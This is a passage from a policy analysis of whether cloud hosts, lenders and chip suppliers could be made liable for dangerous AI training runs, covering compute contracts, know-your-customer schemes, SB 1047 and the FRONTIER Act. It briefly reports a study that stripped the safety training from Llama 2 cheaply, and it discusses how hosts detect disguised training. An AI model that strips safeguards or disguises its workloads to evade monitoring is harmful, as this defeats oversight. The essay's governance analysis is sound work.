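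The SpaceX deals are the easiest to end. Their initial periods run out in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave on 90 days' notice (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term compute. Bloomberg has identified Anthropic as the customer that paid SpaceX $5.0 billion that quarter. If the SpaceX deals ended, Anthropic could therefore lose a large part of its capacity, although less than half, because short-term compute is more expensive.

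That would hurt the business without necessarily stopping a dangerous run. A run of 10^26 calculations would have taken about 3% of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025, so Anthropic could finish it by cutting other work. A run ten times as large would have taken about a third. Larger projects are easier to stop, but stopping runs of most sizes would require Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX to all refuse at about the same time.

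Anthropic has also made it easier to switch suppliers. It spent years building software that spreads its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and it is now leasing its own data centres, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. As these open, cloud hosts will have less power over Anthropic, while its landlords and their lenders will have more. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Almost all of that money falls due after September 2027, so lenders who refused to lend today would mostly affect projects of 2028 and later.

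OpenAI also buys computing from more than one company. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing business, and a few days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Neither laboratory now depends on one host, so a single supplier that withdrew for fear of liability could slow either of them down but probably couldn't stop it.

### Small teams with open models

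Liability can do least to stop small teams that adapt open-weight models, which anyone can run or change because their developers have published the weights. The best of these models are only months behind the leading closed ones, and their developers have already paid for the expensive part of the training.

Adapting an existing model can cost very little. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the safety training from the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 with one chip and less than $200. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made an open model much better at competition mathematics in 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. For a more ambitious project, turning its base model into the reasoning model R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 and using 512 chips. That is still about a twentieth of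 what it reported for the base model's final training run.

None of these projects needs a lender, and a host would have no reason to notice them among its ordinary customers. A team that one host refused could go to another the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in October 2026 that there were more than 200 small AI cloud companies. The team could also buy a suitable chip for about $25,000.

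A supplier's refusal has more effect if the team offers its model to the public. A service with many users needs computing power every day, and people who see what it does can complain to the host. Liability might therefore shut down a public website that sells instructions for cyberattacks, but it would hardly affect a team that adapts a model to design a pathogen and runs it privately.

### State-backed and foreign developers

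American courts can reach a foreign developer's American suppliers more easily than the developer itself. This matters less if the developer has suppliers in its own country.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia do not make advanced chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips. Losing that supply would stop or badly delay a large project in either country, but the American government can already cut it off by refusing export licences, so liability would add little.

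China has its own hosts, banks and chip designers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's chips are weaker than an H100, and even 200,000 H100s would have been only about 11% of what OpenAI was using at the end of the year, though enough for five runs of 10^26 calculations at once. Chinese developers also hold stocks of Nvidia chips bought legally or through smugglers. If American suppliers refused to help, this would therefore limit the number and size of Chinese projects and make them more expensive, and some of the work would move to Chinese suppliers.

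Chinese suppliers have little reason to refuse a customer just because American suppliers have. A 2021 Chinese law lets companies sue anyone who harms them by carrying out certain foreign sanctions, so a Chinese cloud host that dropped a customer to comply with an American rule could be sued in China. A government that wanted the project could also promise to cover the suppliers' losses, or order them to help.

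Small teams can also benefit from open models whose developers and hosts American liability never affected. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a team in Ohio can adapt one of them.

### What a host can find out

A cloud host that wanted to refuse only dangerous customers would first have to identify them, but it can learn much more from its own records about a project's size than about its danger.

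| Fact | Can the host establish it? |
|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Usually, though the real owner may hide behind other companies |
| Total computation | Yes, from chip-hours and billing records |
| Whether the chips are training a model or serving users | Usually, from signals such as power draw |
| What the model is for | Only from what the customer says |
| Whether the developer has run its safety tests | Only if the customer provides evidence |
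| What the finished model can do | Only if someone tests it |

Detecting AI training has become easier. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested whether detection methods work when a customer disguises its activity. Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reported such a test. Its software used nine physical measurements that every modern Nvidia chip already provides, such as power, temperature and memory use. It recognised training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but with 43–87% accuracy on the hardest unfamiliar workloads, including disguised ones.

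It also wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training. A host with 10,000 such jobs would have around 300 false alarms, so it could use the software to decide which jobs to investigate but not to cut anyone off. Even a correct alarm shows only that the customer is training a model, which is probably why it rented the chips, and most training is lawful.

Hosts can also miss a dangerous project if the customer splits its work between them. Each host can total the computing it supplied, but not what the customer used elsewhere, and Ansari notes that a refused customer can divide its work among several hosts or countries. Heim and colleagues suggest that each host should also monitor how fast a customer is computing, since someone who trains a model partly at one host and partly at another must still use a large cluster at each. This would detect the start-up, but not a team using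 16 chips.

Customers could eventually prove more about their work without revealing confidential data. Many AI chips have a protected area that can run a program and certify the result while keeping the data hidden. Heim and colleagues think a developer might use this to show that it had run a particular safety test, though as of 2024 the method had not been fully proven in commercial use. A host that required such proof could know when a test was missing, which is the kind of specific fact that courts have looked for.

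Hosts that own shares in a developer can learn more. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud partners may "gain insight" into its business and its compute needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as putting self-improving AI at the core of the business plan. Amazon and Google can hardly claim to be unaware of such work, though this doesn't mean they know of a breach.

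### Partners who profit from the project

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX could do the most to restrain the two big independent laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, but they also have the most to lose by trying. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about $74 billion on paper, based on a $380 billion valuation of the company that had since risen to $965 billion. SpaceX got 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from certain products that other companies, including Microsoft, sold using its models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

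Suppose that Anthropic planned a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and that the project would raise the value of Amazon's stake by a tenth, or $7.4 billion. Suppose also that Amazon could pay at most $2 trillion. If Amazon was certain that a court would make it pay, its expected liability would be $20 billion, and it would refuse to help. If it put the chance of having to pay at one in ten, its expected liability would be $2 billion, and it would go ahead. The chance of having to pay may be even lower, because it is hard to prove that a company knowingly helped.

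Liability could still change the terms on which Amazon helped. A disaster that destroyed Anthropic would cost Amazon its stake, so halving the risk of one would be worth $370 million to Amazon even without liability. The one-in-ten chance of paying damages would add $1 billion, so Amazon would want precautions costing up to about $1.4 billion. Liability would therefore be more likely to make Amazon set safety conditions than refuse to help.

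Anthropic's published contracts with its partners are mostly about money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes funding that depends on how many chips arrive and how much revenue Anthropic earns. The chip company Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent, at 9% interest, or 13% during a breach. Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. Targets like these reward Anthropic for growing quickly, and a long pause for safety testing could make it miss them.

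Anthropic blacked out large parts of the agreements, including prices and the revenue targets. The rules allow this only for confidential information that a company considers immaterial to investors. The hidden passages probably do not include a clause that let Google switch off the machines over a failed safety test, because such a clause would be hard to call immaterial.

The closest thing to a publicly stated safety condition is Musk's May 2026 statement that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity (Willison 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Fortune (2026) found no such clause in the official announcement. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic. SpaceX has a competing laboratory, so it could gain commercially if Anthropic were accused of being dangerous.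 The same is true of Google and, to a lesser extent, Amazon and Microsoft. A liability rule would give all four companies a respectable reason to cut off a rival.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Their October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's most advanced future models "with appropriate safety guardrails". Such arrangements can make releases safer, but after the Adams estate's claim against Microsoft, a cautious lawyer might advise future partners to stay out of safety decisions.

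An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, avoids that problem. Amazon's standard cloud contract already requires customers to cover Amazon's losses from outsiders' claims about the customers' use of the service, although large laboratories negotiate their own terms. Google's standard terms forbid using its cloud for activities that could reasonably be expected to cause death or injury, which helps Google blame the customer if something goes wrong.

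The value of an indemnity depends on who gives it. The start-up's promise was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so it could cover a $50 billion disaster. Its partners would then have little reason to bargain for safety, but Anthropic would have its own reason to take care because it would bear the loss. In a $10 trillion disaster, Anthropic could cover only about 1% of the harm. Its partners would then have reason to insist on real precautions, but only if they expected to pay for some of the rest.

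A partner that did become worried would probably ask for a pause before it cut off service. Anthropic must pay its three main hosts for the capacity they deliver, whether or not it uses that capacity. A host that persuaded Anthropic to stop a dangerous run could keep collecting rent, while a host that withdrew its machines would lose it. Anthropic would bear most of the cost of the pause, and many of its customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It would therefore resist a long pause unless several of its hosts demanded one.

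## How could a rule reach dangerous work and spare the rest?

If suppliers were strictly liable for whatever a developer did, they would drop many harmless customers, but if they were liable only for knowingly helping with a wrong, the law would seldom apply to a dangerous project before it did harm. Legislators can choose a rule between these two by limiting when liability begins, which customers it concerns and how much suppliers must pay. They can also require suppliers to report a customer instead of refusing it. Each of these choices protects some lawful customers but also leaves a gap that a dangerous developer, or a supplier that profits from one, can exploit.

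### When liability begins

One option is to make suppliers liable only after a regulator has warned them about a particular project or put its developer on a published list. A host then doesn't have to guess which customer is dangerous. Take the host with 1,000 customers, one of them as dangerous as the start-up. Suppose officials find the dangerous customer half the time and also wrongly name five harmless ones. The warnings would prevent $250 million of expected harm and cost the five customers $25 million. Refusing everyone would cost the harmless customers about $5 billion.

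This approach is weak because it depends entirely on officials. A supplier with strong suspicions has no reason to act until a warning arrives, and a listed developer can rent machines through a new company, as the terrorism cases suggest. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that officials who can cut off compute might do so to companies the governing party dislikes.

A compute threshold, which limits the rule to customers using a very large amount of computation, spares the university team with 64 chips. It should be easy to apply because, according to Egan and Heim (2023) in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, most customers use either far less computation than a leading developer or about as much. But a threshold doesn't cover a small model that helps design a pathogen, and a fixed one goes out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the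 Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects the cost of any given capability to fall about tenfold in a year, so a system that cost $170 million to train would cost $17 million a year later. Part of the saving would come from using less computation, so an equally dangerous successor could fall below the threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the developers of the most powerful models, would let regulators raise its threshold but not lower it.

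A safe harbour would protect a host that had made certain checks, even if a dangerous customer got past them. Hosts would then have less reason to avoid looking, a problem the *Prodigy* ruling created. Ball proposes a similar bargain for developers. Developers that volunteered for inspection by government-authorised private bodies could not be sued in tort over their customers' misuse of their models. But a protected firm might do only the listed checks. If a host's inspection missed the dangerous customer one time in five, the host would pay nothing for the miss, and the public would bear the $100 million of expected harm.

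### Penalties, reports and appeals

Capping the penalty gives hosts less reason to refuse customers, but a low cap lets them treat it as a business expense. A fixed penalty also discourages hosts from serving small customers more than large ones. A $10 million penalty outweighs a host's $18,000 profit from the university team if the chance of paying it is above 0.18%, but it can never outweigh the $100 million profit from a start-up that spends $500 million. If the penalty were instead twice the customer's bill, a host that keeps a fifth of each bill as profit would lose money on average with either customer once the chance of paying was above 10%.

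Research on crime suggests that the certainty of punishment deters much more than its severity, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out. Between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce the duty to report large cash transactions, American banks largely ignored it. Egan and Heim write that reporting rose sharply after a single $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

A duty to report a customer lets the customer keep its service while officials decide what to do. Officials may receive more reports than they can read, because a firm that fears a penalty reports everything. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. The 2024 budget for the Treasury bureau that receives them provided for 350 staff, or one employee for more than 13,000 reports. A very high compute threshold would avoid this problem by producing only a handful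 of reports. Officials would still have to be able to act on them, and until they did, the host could keep charging a customer it had reported.

Appeal rights would protect customers from mistakes and political abuse. The FRONTIER Act has a detailed procedure, but it covers government orders against developers, not refusals by hosts. The act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

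Even a 45-day suspension would cost a developer about $86 million if it had to keep paying $2 an hour for each of 40,000 idle chips. But if the chips kept running during the appeal, a dangerous developer could finish half of a three-month training run in that time. An appeal against the government also wouldn't help a customer whose host declined to renew its contract.

### Know-your-customer rules for compute

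Egan and Heim proposed the most complete scheme for hosts. It would apply to customers whose total computation reached the level used to train the leading models, such as GPT-4 in 2023, which cost an estimated $50 million. A host's billing records also count experiments and earlier versions, so the total may be two to four times what the final training run used.

A host would have to do the following:

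- Identify the customer, its directors, and anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it, and check the answers against official registers.
- Ask in general terms what the compute is for, and watch for use that does not fit the answer.
- Set warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off a customer that reaches it without passing the checks.
- Keep records, and report customers that match a high-risk profile to the government.

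The government could order a host to pause or end service to a customer that broke the scheme's rules. Egan and Heim suggest rewarding employees who report violations. They also want to consider extending the scheme to companies that use their own machines, which would otherwise be exempt.

The high-risk profile is the weakest part. It includes names on sanctions and export lists, money from an unclear source, and close ties to countries of concern. A harmless laboratory could match it because a director also worked at a Chinese university, and hosts would probably rather refuse such a customer than report it. The hypothetical start-up, an American company with known owners and a bank loan, would probably not match it, so the host would have no reason to report the start-up despite having a complete file on it.

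Customers could also split their work among hosts, as criminals split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Hosts could catch this by comparing customer lists, but competitors that share such information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim want official guidance on the antitrust question. They also point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find their shared customers without revealing the others.

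Heim and colleagues later proposed four roles for hosts: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say, and enforcing rules by limiting access. Verification would be useful even if hosts never refused anyone service. If a developer told the government that a run used 5 × 10^25 calculations, but its host had billed it for four times as many, officials would know to question the developer.

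No government has adopted either scheme in full. The Commerce Department came closest with a rule it proposed in January 2024. The rule would have required American hosts and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any that trained a very large model. Commerce could have made a host cut off foreign customers involved in malicious cyber activity. It could also have offered a form of safe harbour by excusing hosts from the identity checks if they had an approved programme for deterring abuse.

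Critics, including a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security, thought that checking every foreign customer would do little against hackers, invade privacy and put American hosts at a disadvantage. Heim and colleagues found the proposal too narrow for AI safety. It did not cover American customers, such as the start-up, and it gave officials no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later.

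In January 2025, President Trump repealed the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty. The identity checks also rest on an order from his first term, and Curl and Rozenshtein described them in March 2026 as "in flux". Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. The November 2026 rule on remote access serves part of the same purpose, but it covers only data centres abroad that serve companies based in China and other embargoed countries.

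### California's vetoed cluster duties

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have been the first American law to require hosts to check domestic AI customers. Its best-known provisions concerned developers, but a separate section covered anyone operating a computing cluster that could perform at least 10^20 calculations a second. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer and find out how it was paying and whether it meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years, show them to the attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly.

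The bill required operators to have a shutdown switch but did not specify when to use it. It capped fines at $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million for a series of related violations. The larger cap is a tenth of the profit on a $500 million contract with a 20% margin.

The cluster threshold was also too high, at roughly 100,000 H100s. The start-up's run needs only 40,000, so a host with that many could have trained the model without any duty to ask who the start-up was. Heim and colleagues made the same criticism of a federal reporting rule that used the same figure.

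Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Its successor, SB 53, dropped the duties on operators of computing clusters.

### The proposals of 2026

The main American proposals of 2026 concern developers and the people who inspect them.

| Proposal | Who would have duties | Duties on hosts or lenders | Status |
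|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers and licensed verifiers | None | In a House committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers and registered evaluators | None in published accounts | Anthropic is revising it |
| Amodei's five principles | Developers | None among the five | Outline for legislation |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that members of both parties supported, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, when Democrats take control of both houses (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

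Its heaviest duties depend on spending and revenue, which Rep. Obernolte's office defends as a way to spare smaller companies. Even if the start-up spent more than $1 billion on development, it would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an audit unless it had $50 million of revenue over three years. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the Secretary could suspend its work.

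The suspension power matters to suppliers even though the bill does not mention them. A developer that kept training after a suspension order would break the law, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. A host that helped the start-up hide the run from officials could then be prosecuted under the general federal law on aiding crimes. A host that knew about the order and merely left the machines on would be in the position of the gun-shop owner in *Rosemond*, whose liability the Supreme Court left open. At the maximum penalty of $10 million a day, the start-up would use up its $200 million in 20 days. The bill would not make its host or bank pay after that, even though they still could.

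The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but it would preserve laws that apply to everyone. A state law on customer checks by cloud hosts would seem to survive, as would a negligence or aiding-and-abetting claim against a bank.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, is narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report an imminent risk to the Commerce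 Department within 72 hours. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after similar complaints from safety advocates.

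Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined broader principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. They are risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the most advanced work. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals got a cool reception outside Anthropic. A speed limit would still create the kind of wrong that secondary liability needs, because a cloud host could know that a customer was training during a compulsory wait.

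A draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, covers hosts. Governments would have to move groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities, and ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. That limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so it would catch many more projects that are dangerous. It would also put thousands of ordinary companies and university laboratories under supervision. No government has taken up the treaty.

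### Licences, insurance and direct duties

Instead of relying on secondary liability, a government could license developers, as it licenses nuclear plants. Officials could then judge a project before it starts, and suppliers would know whom they may help. Licensing would also cover Google and Meta, which need no outside host. Critics doubt that officials could judge fast-changing systems well. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and a licensing office could come to favour the large companies it dealt with every day. Curl and Rozenshtein call the licensing of training runs "speculative".

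If insurance were compulsory, insurers would have the same reason as a liable host to insist on the $20 million safety programme, and they have more practice in judging risks. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest modelling the scheme on the American system for nuclear accidents. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and after a large accident all operators pay into a common fund. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion. A similar arrangement for AI would cover about a third of the start-up's $50 billion disaster, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, so they might refuse to cover any ambitious project.

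Direct duties on hosts, such as those in SB 1047, are easier to enforce than liability for helping. An inspector can check whether a host identified its customers without waiting for a disaster or proving what an executive knew. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the largest hosts are American and can cut off a customer immediately. Critics argue that developers may move to hosts abroad, and that a host can formally comply with every rule while dangerous work continues.

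Secondary liability has an advantage over all three because victims and their lawyers can use it even if regulators are slow, badly funded or friendly with the industry, and it can apply to conduct that no legislator foresaw. Critics reply that it works late and unpredictably, and that it is hard to say which company could have prevented an accident most cheaply. Secondary liability seems most useful for enforcing a direct duty. A regulator would identify the dangerous project, and suppliers that kept supplying it would be liable.

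### A narrow rule and the start-up's suppliers

A rule along those lines might have these elements:

- It covers training runs above 10^26 calculations. The regulator reviews the figure every year and may raise or lower it.
- Before signing a contract that would supply half that amount, a host identifies the customer and its owners. It tells the regulator when a run passes the full amount.
- The regulator may order a developer to stop a particular run if the developer has broken a safety law or the run poses an imminent danger of mass harm. It sends the order to the developer's known suppliers.
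- From the next day, suppliers that have received the order may not help the run continue. They may go on serving the developer's existing products and paying its staff.
- A supplier that disobeys pays twice the value of what it supplied after the order. Anyone the run injures can also sue it.
- Suppliers that have received no order are not liable under this rule unless they helped to hide the run. A host that a customer deceived is protected if it made its checks.
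- The developer gets a hearing within ten days, at which the regulator must justify the order. The order expires after 45 days unless the regulator renews it on new findings.

Suppose a law requires the start-up to carry out its $20 million testing programme, but the start-up secretly skips it. The regulator finds out 30 days into a 90-day run on 40,000 rented chips and issues an order.

The host identified the start-up before signing, because the contract was large enough to require a check. If the host obeys the order, it loses up to $115 million of rent, of which $23 million is profit. If it ignores the order for the remaining 60 days, it risks a $230 million penalty, so the penalty alone should be enough to make it obey if the chance of paying is above 10%. The start-up could divide the remaining work among ten other hosts, each supplying too little to have to check it. That would be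 slow and awkward, because developers prefer a single cluster with fast connections, but the rule would not prevent it.

Before the order, the bank was free to study the risks and demand the testing programme without becoming liable under this rule. Suppose it has lent $750 million and a last instalment of $250 million is now due. Paying it towards the run would cost the bank a $500 million penalty. But if withholding it would bankrupt the start-up and lose the bank $600 million, the bank would do better to pay even if it was certain to be caught. The exception for wages makes bankruptcy less likely, because the bank can keep the company alive until the order expires or the hearing ends. It also weakens the rule, since money for wages frees other money for the run.

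The reseller owes nothing for chips it delivered before the order, but it must hold back any shipment for the run that is still in its warehouse. If that shipment is worth $100 million and the profit margin is 10%, the reseller would gain $10 million by delivering it and risk a $200 million penalty, so it should hold the chips if the chance of paying the penalty is above 5%. The rule is less effective if the start-up spends its whole $1 billion loan on 40,000 chips at $25,000 each and runs them itself. No host could then switch them off, unless the law treated whoever supplied the building and electricity as a host.

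In the original example, the start-up breaks no law and its project carries a 1% risk of disaster. The host would report the size of the training run, and all three suppliers would carry on. The regulator could intervene only if it treated a 1% chance of disaster as an imminent danger. To stop such projects, a legislature would have to say how large a risk is too large, and the FRONTIER Act refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk.
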